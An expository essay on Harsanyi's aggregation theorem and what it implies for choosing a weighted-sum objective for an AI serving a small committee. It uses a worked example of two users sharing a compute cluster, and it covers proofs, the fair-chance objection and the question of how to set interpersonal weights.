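# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, the fair-chance objection, and the choice of an AI objective for a committee

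## A committee, its options and the risks it must judge

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955, is a result in welfare economics about combining several people's preferences into one ranking. It assumes that each person judges risky options in a certain standard way, and that the group ranking does the same and never goes against the members when they all agree. Harsanyi showed that such a ranking must come from multiplying each member's utilities (numbers that measure how strongly that person prefers each outcome) by a fixed weight and adding the results. Economists have argued about the theorem's ethical meaning ever since. Writers on artificial intelligence took it up for a more practical reason. An AI system may have to act for several people who want different things, and its designers have to decide what it should maximise.

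*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises treating human preferences as the thing AI should satisfy, grants that the task of assisting one person is relatively clear but calls the task of assisting several, especially when their values conflict, "far less obvious". In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 language models on serving several users at once. In one test, users' instructions could conflict, as when a chief executive ordered a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asked to continue it. Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when they conflicted than when they were compatible. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%, and that of the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%.

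That test had a right answer because company interest and rank determined in advance who should win. Without such a rule, there is no correct answer to score against. Yang and colleagues write down a general objective, a weighted sum of the users' utilities with weights that someone outside the system supplies, but they leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. We therefore still need to ask whether the objective should be a weighted sum.

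A much smaller case is enough to show the arithmetic. An AI system allocates one week on a compute cluster, a bank of shared processors, for Ana and Ben, who each have a job to run. They are its *committee*, the people it acts for, and each of them is a *member*. The *committee objective* is the single ranking of options, or the function expressing that ranking, that designers build the AI to pursue. The AI has four options.

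| Option | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the week | 1 | 0 |
| Ben gets the week | 0 | 1 |
| They split the week | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The cluster stands idle | 0 | 0 |

Each member cares only about their own job, so Ana is indifferent between Ben using the cluster for a week and the cluster sitting idle. Expected utility theory does not require this selfishness, but it keeps the example simple. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Harsanyi's theorem also applies most naturally to self-regarding preferences.

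### Lotteries and the utility scale

The ones and zeros in the table only mark each member's best and worst outcomes. The 0.4 shows how far an outcome lies between those two, which a plain ranking would omit. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag 2024) retells an example of Pearce's that shows how much this omission can matter. Four of five kindergarten children prefer option x to option y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth prefers y because it would cure an illness that is fatal to that child under x. Judged by the rankings alone, x looks better, because the rankings don't show how far apart the options are for each child.

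Economists infer that distance from choices under risk. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome is a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. Nearly everything an AI can do for Ana is a lottery, since her job may crash halfway. We assume that everyone knows and agrees on the probabilities, as with a fair coin.

Ana can choose between the split and a gamble that gives her the whole week with probability p and nothing otherwise. She takes the gamble if p is 0.9 and the split if p is 0.1, and in this example she is indifferent when p is 0.4. Her utility for the split is therefore 0.4, on a scale where getting nothing is 0 and getting the whole week is 1. Half the week is worth less than half as much to her as the whole week, perhaps because her job takes a day to load.

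A lottery's *expected utility* is the average of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(o_k)$$

where $o_k$ is an outcome of the lottery $L$, $p_k$ its probability and $u$ the member's utility function. This looks like an extra assumption about how people feel about risk. It is closer to bookkeeping, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show by substitution. Take a lottery with an even chance of the split and of the whole week for Ana. She is indifferent between the split and a 40% chance of the whole week, so put that gamble in the split's place. She now has a 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 chance of the whole week and otherwise nothing. By the definition of the scale the lottery has utility 0.7, which is also the average of 0.4 and 1.

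The substitution is legitimate only if Ana's preferences hang together. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 what that takes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives their conditions as four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C. Someone who violates this may pay to swap one thing for another until she is back where she started, minus the money.
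- *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This is why the point at 0.4 exists at all. Many people say they would accept no risk of death for ten dollars, though they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.
- *Independence.* Her preference between two lotteries survives when both are mixed, in equal proportion, with the same third lottery.

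Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents her as maximising expected utility. As a description of Ana and Ben, the axioms may be false. Whether the committee objective should satisfy them is a design decision, and a designer who dislikes one of them can try to build a system without it.

The same theorem fixes Ana's utilities only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, which are as arbitrary as those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. Her scale ran from 0 to 1, but we could multiply all her utilities by 50 and add 20, which gives 20 for getting nothing, 40 for the split and 70 for the week. An even chance of the week then has an expected utility of 45 against the split's 40, where before it had 0.5 against 0.4, so she still prefers the gamble. Multiplying her utilities by any positive number and adding any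 constant leaves all her choices unchanged.

Other changes misrepresent Ana's preferences about risk even when they preserve the order of her options. Squaring her original utilities lowers the split to 0.16 and leaves the endpoints unchanged. She would then appear to prefer a 30% chance of the week (0.3) to the split, when she actually prefers the split.

The arbitrary choice of scale matters once there are two members. On the original scales, giving the week to Ana and giving it to Ben each score a total of 1. If Ana's scale instead runs from 20 to 70 while Ben's stays at 0 to 1, giving her the week scores 70 and giving it to him scores 21, even though neither person's preferences have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares assuming that a utility of 10 means the same for two people to assuming that an A in differential equations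 equals an A in basket weaving. Any rule that adds members' utilities therefore needs weights to convert between their scales, and the members' choices between lotteries do not determine those weights.

### The independence axiom

Most of the later argument depends on the independence axiom. Ana prefers the split (0.4) to a 30% chance of the whole week (0.3). Suppose she now learns that a power failure has an even chance of shutting the cluster down for the week, whatever the AI decides. She must now choose between a 50% chance of the split and a 15% chance of the whole week. Independence requires that she still favour the split, which still has the higher expected utility (0.2 against 0.15). This requirement is attractive because both options leave her with nothing if the power fails, and if the power stays on, she faces the choice she has already made.

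People often make choices that violate independence. The French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of such choices in the early 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the sure money. The second choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people choose the larger prize. The second choice differs from the first only in that a 66% chance of $2,400 has been replaced by a 66% chance of nothing in both options. Independence implies that this change should not affect which option a person prefers, because it is the same for both.

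A common explanation is that people feel regret, which makes ending up with nothing worse when they could have taken $2,400 for certain. On that view, the value of an outcome depends on what else might have happened. One can treat this as a mistake, include the regret in the description of the outcome, or give up the axiom. A very similar choice arises when a committee objective ranks the options and what else might have happened is that the other member won.

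### Respecting agreement

So far nothing ties the committee objective to Ana and Ben. Two conditions do that, both named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

*Pareto indifference* holds when the committee objective is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. For example, the AI might have to choose between the certain split and a lottery that gives Ana the week with probability 0.4, gives it to Ben with probability 0.4, and leaves the cluster idle with probability 0.2. Ana and Ben each have an expected utility of 0.4 under either option, so both are indifferent, and the committee objective must be too. An onlooker might object that the lottery is certain to leave at least one of them with nothing and has a one-in-five chance of wasting the machine. Pareto indifference rules out acting on that objection unless Ana or Ben shares it.

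*Strong Pareto* requires the committee objective to rank one lottery above another if at least one member prefers the first and none prefers the second. So the AI must rank giving Ana the week above leaving the cluster idle, since she gains and Ben does not care. Peitler and Schlag use the name for a slightly stronger condition, which also requires the objective to rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member finds it at least as good. Their version therefore implies Pareto indifference.

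The argument for both conditions is that the AI acts for these two people and nobody else. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this idea ethical individualism, meaning that how we evaluate options for the group depends only on how we evaluate them for its members, with no separate interest of the state or the culture to weigh against theirs. That seems about right as a default for a committee's AI, though the onlooker's objection to the 40–40–20 lottery suggests a case where the default could need an exception.

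### Before and after the coin lands

Suppose the AI tosses a fair coin and gives Ana the week if it lands heads and Ben the week if it lands tails. There are two ways to describe how this affects them.

Judging the coin toss *ex ante* means considering the members' prospects before the coin lands. Each member has an even chance of getting 1 or 0, so their expected utilities are (0.5, 0.5). Judging it *ex post* means considering what they end up with after it lands, which is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), never (0.5, 0.5).

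The two views can disagree about which option is better. Ex ante, each member expects 0.5 from the toss and 0.4 from the split, so strong Pareto requires the AI to prefer the toss. Someone who cares about how equal the final shares are may still favour the split, because the toss is certain to leave one person with everything and the other with nothing. The Pareto conditions stated here apply to lotteries, so they reflect the ex ante view, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call their version Ex-Ante Pareto for this reason. They also cite several philosophers who reject the condition for uncertain prospects but keep it for certain outcomes. Restricting it this way does not change how the split compares with an idle cluster, for example.

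The toss and simply giving Ana the week differ little ex post, because one member gets everything either way. If the toss is fairer, that must be because of how it distributes the chances, whatever the final outcome. This is called *ex ante fairness*, and people disagree about whether a committee objective should give it any value.

Harsanyi's claim is that the pieces above leave a designer very little freedom. If Ana and Ben rank lotteries by expected utility, the committee objective does so too, and it satisfies the Pareto conditions, then it must rank options by

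$$U = w_A u_A + w_B u_B$$

with fixed weights $w_A$ and $w_B$. The choice of Pareto condition affects the weights' signs. In the version that Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, condenses from the economist John Weymark, Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, and the addition of strong Pareto makes them all positive. Their sizes stay open. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), which asks whose values a powerful machine should serve, presents this sum for two people as Harsanyi's recommendation, though it goes on to argue that the sum serves them badly once their beliefs differ.

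The other claim comes from the economist Peter Diamond, who objected in 1967 that a weighted sum gives no value to a fair chance. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) cites his paper among those on what the theorem means for distributional equity. With both weights at 1, giving Ana the week scores 1 + 0 and tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5. Both total 1, so an AI that maximises the sum has no reason to toss the coin.

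## The aggregation theorem and its proof

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, stated the theorem for a whole society, but nothing in it depends on size. Take a fixed list of outcomes, a fixed list of members, and all the lotteries over those outcomes, with probabilities that everyone accepts. The premises are:

1. Each member ranks the lotteries by expected utility.
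2. The committee objective also ranks the lotteries by expected utility.
3. The committee objective satisfies Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the objective.

Write $u_i(L)$ for member $i$'s expected utility from lottery $L$, and $U(L)$ for the expected utility that the committee objective assigns to it. The conclusion is that there are fixed numbers $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and $b$ such that, for every lottery,

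$$U(L) = w_1 u_1(L) + \dots + w_n u_n(L) + b$$

The constant $b$ only moves the zero of the committee's scale and never affects a choice. Weymark (1994), in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem with Alternative Pareto Principles*, calls this formula Harsanyi's Aggregation Equation and points out that Pareto indifference is the only link between the members' preferences and the group's. The addition in the formula comes from the arithmetic of probability and is not stated in any of the premises.

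Harsanyi took his version of expected utility theory from the economist Jacob Marschak. He thought the theory depended mainly on one of Marschak's postulates, a version of the independence axiom for equally good prospects.

### The proof for Ana and Ben

With only four options, the argument takes a few lines. The zero of the committee's scale is arbitrary, so we can set the idle cluster at 0. We write $w_A$ for the committee's value for Ana getting the week and $w_B$ for its value for Ben getting the week. So far, these two numbers could be anything. Only the value of the split remains to be determined.

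Both members are indifferent between the split and the 40–40–20 lottery (Ana, Ben, idle), so by Pareto indifference the two have the same value for the committee. By expected utility, the lottery's value is the average of the values of its outcomes. So

$$U(\text{split}) = 0.4\,w_A + 0.4\,w_B + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.4\,(w_A + w_B)$$

which is the weighted sum of the members' utilities for the split.

This rules out an equality bonus. With both weights at 1, the split must be worth 0.8. Suppose a designer who likes equal shares sets it at 0.9 instead. The AI will then rank the split above the 40–40–20 lottery, although Ana and Ben are both indifferent between the two, which violates Pareto indifference. The designer might respond by giving the lottery the same bonus, on the grounds that it offers both members equal prospects. But then the lottery is worth 0.9 while its outcomes average 0.8, so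 the objective no longer ranks lotteries by expected utility.

If neither weight is negative and at least one is positive, this split never maximizes the weighted sum. Giving the week to the member with the larger weight scores at least half the total weight, while the split scores only 0.4 of it.

The argument needs another step if sharing works so well that the split is worth, say, 0.7 to each member, because no lottery can give Ana and Ben each a 70% chance of the week. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's elementary proof solves this by halving the utilities. A coin toss between the split and an idle cluster gives each member an expected utility of 0.35, and so does a lottery that gives each of them a 35% chance of the week and otherwise leaves the cluster idle. The committee must therefore value the coin toss at $0.35\,(w_A + w_B)$, and the split itself at twice that, $0.7\,(w_A + w_B)$. With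 equal weights of 1, the split is worth 1.4, and the AI would choose it. Maximizing a weighted sum can therefore favor sharing, provided that sharing produces more utility in total.

### The proof in general

The general proof has the same structure but works for any number of members and outcomes.

**Expected utilities are linear in probabilities.** A lottery can be written as its list of probabilities, $p = (p_1, \dots, p_m)$, and its expected utility is $u_i(p) = \sum_k p_k u_i(o_k)$. A lottery that gives $p$ with probability $\lambda$ and $q$ otherwise therefore has expected utility $\lambda u_i(p) + (1-\lambda) u_i(q)$. By premise 2, the same holds for $U$. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, calls functions with this property mixture-preserving and notes that, on a set of lotteries, they are exactly the linear functions plus a constant.

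The difference $d = p - q$ between two lotteries lists the change in each outcome's probability when $p$ replaces $q$, so its entries add up to zero. Let $u_i(d) = \sum_k d_k u_i(o_k)$, which equals $u_i(p) - u_i(q)$, and define $U(d)$ in the same way. Conversely, any nonzero list $d$ that adds up to zero is a positive multiple of a difference between two lotteries. The positive entries of $d$ have the same total $t$ as the negative entries with their signs reversed, so dividing each set by $t$, and giving all other outcomes probability zero, produces lotteries $p$ and $q$ with $d = t(p - q)$.

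**The committee's value depends only on the members' expected utilities.** Suppose $u_i(d) = 0$ for every member. Then $d$ is a multiple of a difference between two lotteries that leave every member indifferent. By Pareto indifference the committee objective is indifferent between them too, so $U(d) = 0$. Now take two changes, $d$ and $d'$, that affect every member's expected utility equally. Their difference $d - d'$ changes nothing for anyone, so $U(d) = U(d')$. The effect on $U$ is therefore some function $F$ of the effects on the members:

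$$U(d) = F(u_1(d), \dots, u_n(d))$$

**A linear function that vanishes wherever all the members' functions vanish is a combination of them.** Adding two changes adds their effects on each member and also their effects on $U$. Doubling a change doubles both. So $F$ is linear. A linear function of $n$ numbers multiplies each by a constant and adds the results, and those constants are the weights:

$$U(d) = w_1 u_1(d) + \dots + w_n u_n(d)$$

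If some combinations of $n$ numbers don't arise as possible changes, $F$ is at first defined only on those that do. We can extend it linearly to the rest, usually in more than one way. Finally, we fix any lottery $q$ and set $b = U(q) - \sum_i w_i u_i(q)$, which gives the equation in the theorem.

Lotteries matter here because they produce combinations of utilities between those of the certain outcomes. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, reduce the theorem to this geometric fact. They require the attainable combinations of utilities to form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A coin toss between two outcomes can reach any point on the line between them, depending on the coin's bias. If the AI only had to rank the four certain outcomes, Pareto indifference would impose no constraint, because no two of them leave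 both Ana and Ben indifferent. The designer could then give the split any value.

### Which weights the premises allow

Pareto indifference alone allows the AI's objective to give a member's utility a negative weight. For example, $u_A - u_B$ satisfies all three premises but ranks leaving the cluster idle above giving Ben the week. Harsanyi says in a footnote that ruling out negative weights takes a further postulate.

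*Semistrong Pareto* is enough for that. It requires the objective to rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member finds it at least as good. Ben prefers getting the week to leaving the cluster idle, and Ana is indifferent, so the committee's value for giving Ben the week, $w_B$, cannot be below 0. It can be 0, because an AI that maximises Ana's utility and ignores Ben satisfies semistrong Pareto.

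Strong Pareto excludes that AI by requiring an AI to rank Ben's week strictly above an idle cluster, which makes $w_B$ positive. This gives Ben little protection, because an AI with a weight of 0.001 for Ben and 1 for Ana will still give Ana the week every time.

These arguments depend on the AI's ability to help Ben without affecting Ana. Pivato, following Weymark, calls the general condition Independent Prospects, which holds when, for each member, there are two lotteries such that the member prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent. Under this condition, the weights are unique up to a common scaling factor, so weights of 1 and 2 are equivalent to weights of 10 and 20.

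Without it, different weights can describe the same objective. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the same job to run and have identical utilities. Then $3u_A - u_B$ and $u_A + u_B$ are the same function, so the minus sign doesn't show that the objective works against Ben. In such a case, semistrong or strong Pareto guarantees that a suitable set of weights exists, even if the objective can also be written with a negative weight. Or suppose their interests are exactly opposed, with $u_B = 1 - u_A$. Weights of 2 and 1 then produce the same ranking as weights of 5 and 4, because only the difference between the weights matters.

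The theorem applies only to a single profile, that is, to one fixed set of utilities for Ana and Ben. If Ana's utilities change, the premises allow the weights to change too. The economist Amartya Sen raised this as one of his objections to Harsanyi, and Coulhon and Mongin (1989) accept that the theorem has this limit.

Mongin later proved a version that covers every possible set of members' utilities at once. It adds the condition that the ranking of two lotteries depends only on the utility each member gets from them. The weights then stay the same whatever the members come to want, which seems closer to what a designer would need for an AI with changing users. But this version takes the utility numbers themselves as its input, so writing Ana's utilities on a larger scale would give her more influence.

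### The gap in Harsanyi's proof

Harsanyi's conclusion has held up better than his original proof, which Coulhon and Mongin call "faulty" and replace in *Social choice theory in the case of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities* (1989).

Mongin indicates where proofs of this kind can go wrong. Most of the early ones used attainability conditions, which assume that some lottery gives the members whatever combination of utilities the argument needs. For instance, a proof might find a member's weight from a lottery that gives that member a utility of 1 and everyone else 0. This method fails if the committee gains a third member, Cleo, who supervises both projects and whose utility is always the average of Ana's and Ben's, because no lottery can give Cleo 1 while leaving the other two at 0.

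One could respond by restricting the theorem to committees without a Cleo, but this turned out to be unnecessary. The philosopher Michael Resnik published *A Restriction on a Theorem of Harsanyi* in 1983, and Fishburn took up the problem the following year in *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem*. According to Mongin, his 1989 paper with Coulhon showed that the proof does not need attainability conditions.

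The general proof above doesn't need them either. Including Cleo complicates it only where $F$ has to be extended to combinations of utilities that no lottery produces. The weights are then no longer unique, since giving Ana and Ben a weight of 1 each and Cleo 0 is the same as giving Cleo a weight of 2 and the others 0. People have kept looking for shorter proofs since then. Hänni (2023) gives a succinct one in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, partly out of interest in how a group of agents can itself act as an agent.

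### Weakening Pareto indifference

If we keep expected utility for everyone but drop Pareto indifference, the committee objective can assign any values to the four outcomes, as long as it values each lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. It can then include the equality bonus again, or any other concern that the members don't share.

A less drastic option is to apply the Pareto conditions only to outcomes that are certain. The AI could then, for example, maximise the expected value of $\sqrt{u_A} + \sqrt{u_B}$, where the square roots give extra weight to whoever ends up with less. The split scores about 1.26 and a coin toss for the whole week scores 1, so the AI splits the week even though both members would prefer the toss.

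The theorem still holds approximately when the Pareto condition is slightly violated. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) proves this by replacing semistrong Pareto with a tolerant version. When every member finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, the objective must satisfy $U(x) \geq U(y) - \epsilon$, so the AI may overrule a unanimous committee only by a margin of $\epsilon$ or less. An objective meets this condition if and only if some weighted sum with non-negative weights stays within $\epsilon/2$ of it at every lottery. The same bound holds for a tolerant version of Pareto indifference, except that the weights may have any sign.

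If both weights in the example are 1, a bonus of 0.3 for the split raises its value to the committee from 0.8 to 1.1. The split and the 40–40–20 lottery are equally good for each member, but their values to the committee now differ by 0.3. This is the largest violation, so $\epsilon$ is 0.3, and there should be a weighted sum within 0.15 of the committee's values. One such sum is $u_A + u_B + 0.15$, which is 0.15 too high for the idle cluster and for either member getting the week, and 0.15 too low for the split.

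But the AI now picks the split, at 1.1 against 1, which it would not do under any sum with positive weights. An objective can be close in value to a weighted sum and still lead to a different choice when the options have similar scores. Even so, an AI that maximises such an objective never falls more than $\epsilon$ short of the best available score on the nearby weighted sum, and here it falls 0.2 short.

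This result is more reassuring the smaller $\epsilon$ is relative to the committee's whole scale. Nascimento adapts an example of Weymark's in which two members have opposite views about outcome A and are both indifferent between outcomes B and C. Suppose the objective gives B a value of 1 and gives A and C a value of 0. It then depends entirely on a distinction that neither member cares about, and the tolerant condition fails for every $\epsilon$ smaller than the objective's full range. If C is worth 0.9 instead of 0, the condition holds with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1. The tolerant version of strong Pareto is also too weak to guarantee positive weights, so Nascimento adds a more technical condition to guarantee them.

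### Giving up expected utility

If the committee objective no longer has to rank lotteries by expected utility, part of the proof still holds. Pareto indifference still makes the ranking depend only on the members' expected utilities, but it can now depend on them in any way. For example, the AI could rank lotteries by the lower of the two members' expected utilities, which scores the coin toss 0.5, the split 0.4 and giving Ana the week 0. People who want to value equal chances can therefore do so by dropping the expected-utility requirement.

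Dropping expected utility for the members, by contrast, soon makes the remaining premises conflict. Suppose Ana makes the choices Allais described, which violate independence, between lotteries that affect only her. Ben is indifferent, so strong Pareto requires the committee objective to match her preferences. The objective then violates independence too, so it doesn't rank lotteries by expected utility. It can avoid this only by giving up strong Pareto, for example by ignoring Ana. Zuber proves a much more general impossibility result in a setting where people also form their own probabilities. The exception is when the members and the decision-maker all maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs.

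The next step is to drop expected utility for everybody. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) does this, but it starts from a different theorem. It separates two results that are often conflated under Harsanyi's name. The *aggregation theorem*, proved above, yields a weighted sum without assuming comparisons between people. The *utilitarian theorem* assumes such comparisons and yields an unweighted sum. In earlier work, the same three authors generalised the aggregation theorem by dropping completeness and continuity and allowing infinitely many members. The 2020 paper generalises the utilitarian theorem, and it drops independence as well.

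It assumes a single ranking of personal prospects that applies to everyone, so that a given chance of a given level of welfare is equally good whether Ana or Ben has it. Three axioms in the spirit of Pareto and impartiality then determine how the group must rank lotteries, without assuming any of the main expected utility axioms. The resulting ranking corresponds to a version of the veil of ignorance in which one judges each option as if one had an equal chance of being any member.

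Suppose that Ana and Ben are alike in this way. Giving Ana the week then amounts to an even chance of a week or nothing, and so does the coin toss, so the two tie. The split amounts to getting the split for certain. Ana is indifferent between that and a 40% chance of the week, so she prefers the 50% chance, and the split ranks below the other two options. A sum with equal weights gives the same ranking, and the reasoning does not use independence. McCarthy and colleagues confirm that their axioms keep Harsanyi's indifference to equality, both before and after the uncertainty is resolved. So a defender of fair chances has to reject at least one of their three axioms, because rejecting expected utility theory alone is not enough.

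The method allows some rankings that look quite unlike a sum. If people judge their own prospects by giving extra weight to the worst possibilities, the group ranking gives extra weight to whoever is worst off, which economists usually regard as egalitarian. But given the paper's axioms, independence for individuals is essentially equivalent to suitably strong Pareto conditions for the group. A designer who drops independence but insists on a strong enough Pareto condition therefore still gets expected total utility, apart from a technical qualification about irrational probabilities.

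All of this assumes that one ranking of prospects fits every member, and McCarthy and colleagues accept that some people will find this assumption controversial. They point out that Harsanyi's aggregation theorem still applies when members have different values or conflicting views about welfare. Most committees have such differences, including this one if Ben turns out to be more cautious than Ana. For these committees, the result is a weighted sum, and somebody still has to choose the weights.

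## What the weights mean and who sets them

Doubling all of Ben's utilities changes none of his choices, but it can change the AI's. With both weights at 1, giving Ana the week still scores 1, while giving it to Ben now scores 2. The AI was indifferent before, but now it always gives Ben the week unless the designer halves Ben's weight.

Both versions of the AI satisfy Harsanyi's premises, as does an AI with any other pair of positive weights. The theorem proves that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. Somebody has to set them, if only by default, as developers do when they train a system on many people's pooled comparisons without writing down any weights. "Equal weights" doesn't specify an objective until somebody has also fixed the utility scales.

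Weights are easiest to understand as an exchange rate between members. If Ben has a weight of 2 and Ana a weight of 1 on the original scales, the AI is indifferent between giving Ana the week for certain and taking a 50% chance of giving it to Ben and a 50% chance of leaving the cluster idle. How much this rate matters depends on the options. If splitting the week is worth 0.4 to each member, the slightest difference in weight decides who gets the whole week. If the split is worth 0.7 to each, the AI chooses it as long as neither member has more than 70% of the total weight, so the committee could disagree widely about the weights without changing the outcome.

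According to Mongin, the philosopher John Broome argued that the premises already require a designer to compare Ana with Ben, because the objective has to rank every pair of options, including pairs where one option is better for Ana and the other is better for Ben. Mongin agrees that the premises involve a hidden comparison but doubts that any single premise contains it. Harsanyi denied that the theorem depended on such comparisons.

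### Do the utilities measure well-being?

One way to set the exchange rate would be to ask how much good the week does each member. Sen and Weymark doubt that the utilities in Harsanyi's sum can show this, because those utilities come from choices under risk and need not measure how well off anyone is.

Suppose that well-being is separate from utility and that, for both members, it equals the square root of utility. Total well-being is then $\sqrt{u_A} + \sqrt{u_B}$, which, as before, is highest for the split. A Benthamite utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being, would split the week, but an AI that maximises $u_A + u_B$ would not. The AI's objective is the sum of the squares of the members' well-being, which favours concentrating the benefits on one person.

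Whether an objective looks like plain addition depends on the numbers we start from. A designer who treated the utilities themselves as measures of well-being would see the sum of their square roots as giving special weight to the worse-off. Weymark concluded that the linear form of Harsanyi's formula has no ethical significance, since economists could represent the same preferences equally well with other numbers. Sen objected that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" of which social welfare could be the sum.

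Harsanyi replied by accusing Sen of a "camouflage operation", using the sum to choose policies while refusing to call it a sum of people's welfare. He also thought that choices under risk reveal how much importance a person attaches to different outcomes. Mongin notes that most decision theorists reject this, that the evidence is mostly unfavourable to it, and that only a normative claim could link such choices to importance.

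The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that the objection is mostly about words. She imagines a team moving cubic packages of different sizes. Everyone agrees which package is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves thinks "well-being" was similarly unsettled before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better for someone, but "how much better" had no fixed meaning. If so, Harsanyi was free to make the word precise by tying it to choices under risk, much as physicists had to decide what "mass" would mean after relativity.

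Greaves's argument is weaker if another scale is available, and she considers three. The first counts the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, which she finds doubtful. The second looks for a physical quantity in the brain that determines happiness, which she considers unsettled. The third adds up separate contributions from things like health and housing, which she finds hard to justify because the value of one part of a life often depends on the others. Her conclusion is tentative, but if she is right, a committee that wants its AI to maximise well-being must first decide what it means by "well-being".

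Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give a formal reply that accepts Sen's independent concept of well-being. They start with an old-fashioned utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. The measure of well-being only has to rank these outcomes for each member as that member does. The crucial assumption is that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference.

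Let $a$ and $b$ be Ana's and Ben's levels of well-being. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking gives an outcome the value $f_A(a) + f_B(b)$, where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the members' weighted utilities, written as functions of their well-being. Now compare an outcome where Ana has $h$ more well-being with one where Ben has $h$ more. The totals are equal, so the utilitarian is indifferent:

$$f_A(a+h) + f_B(b) = f_A(a) + f_B(b+h)$$

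Rearranging gives

$$f_A(a+h) - f_A(a) = f_B(b+h) - f_B(b)$$

The left side doesn't depend on $b$ and the right side doesn't depend on $a$, so an extra $h$ of well-being must add the same amount of weighted utility whatever a member's starting level. If the functions are also continuous, they are straight lines, and well-being is the same as utility apart from the choice of zero and unit.

This proof requires outcomes that change the members' well-being smoothly and separately, such as every possible division of the week's hours, including divisions that leave some hours unused. But the four original options are enough to show the problem if well-being is the square root of utility. The old-fashioned utilitarian then ranks the split first, which no weighted sum of utilities with positive weights does. By Harsanyi's theorem, this utilitarian's ranking of lotteries must therefore violate either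 expected utility or the Pareto conditions.

A utilitarian could accept that. If Ana's choices between gambles are a poor guide to her well-being, the AI could maximise expected total well-being and treat her preference for the gamble as a mistake. This keeps expected utility and gives up Pareto indifference. Fleurbaey and Mongin allow for this reply and consider doubts about the Pareto and expected utility conditions serious. They argue that a critic must then dispute the premises, and can't accept them while calling the conclusion irrelevant to utilitarianism. I think they are right, but their argument is less useful for setting the weights. Greaves, like Fleurbaey and Mongin, accepts that Harsanyi's theorem yields only a *weighted* form of utilitarianism.

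### Where equal weights come from

Rescaling people's utilities can turn any set of positive weights into weights of 1, however unequal they were. For example, if an AI gives Ana a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of 0.001, dividing Ben's utilities by 1,000 makes both weights 1. Mongin rejects this way of getting equal weights because the original theorem contains no rule for which rescalings are legitimate.

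The AI's ranking of the options shouldn't depend on which member has which utilities. If Ana and Ben swapped utilities, the ranking should stay the same. But Harsanyi's original theorem covers only one profile of utilities, so it has no swapped profile to compare. Mongin's multi-profile version includes the swapped profile and uses the same weights for every profile. When members have different beliefs, though, there is a separate case for weights that shift with evidence.

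With many profiles available, Mongin can add the axiom of *anonymity*, under which swapping the members' utility functions leaves the committee's ranking unchanged. An outcome with utilities (1, 0) must then be exactly as good as one with utilities (0, 1), so the two weights are equal.

*A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, by d'Aspremont and Mongin, keeps everyone's preferences fixed across profiles and varies only the utility scales that represent them. Like Mongin's version, it assumes that the utility numbers alone determine the ranking, even when they come from different scales. The result is fixed weights, or equal weights if anonymity is added. But the equal weights apply to units that someone has already declared comparable.

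Mongin proves that, under the usual conditions, the AI can't fairly ignore the scales of the members' utilities. If its objective satisfies strong Pareto, ranks any two options using only the members' utilities for those two, and stays the same when we change one member's zero or unit, then one member must be a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. For example, if a weighted sum gives both Ana and Ben positive weights and they disagree about two options, we can always reverse the AI's choice by multiplying Ben's utilities by a large enough or small enough positive number. We can't do this if the sum ignores one of them, but then that member can at most break ties.

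In his 1953 impartial-observer argument, Harsanyi derived equal weights by imagining someone who chooses for the committee from behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being any member. If this person follows expected utility theory, they score each option by $\tfrac{1}{2}u_A + \tfrac{1}{2}u_B$, so the equal weights come from the equal chances. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device but thought people in this position would choose whatever was best for the worst-off.

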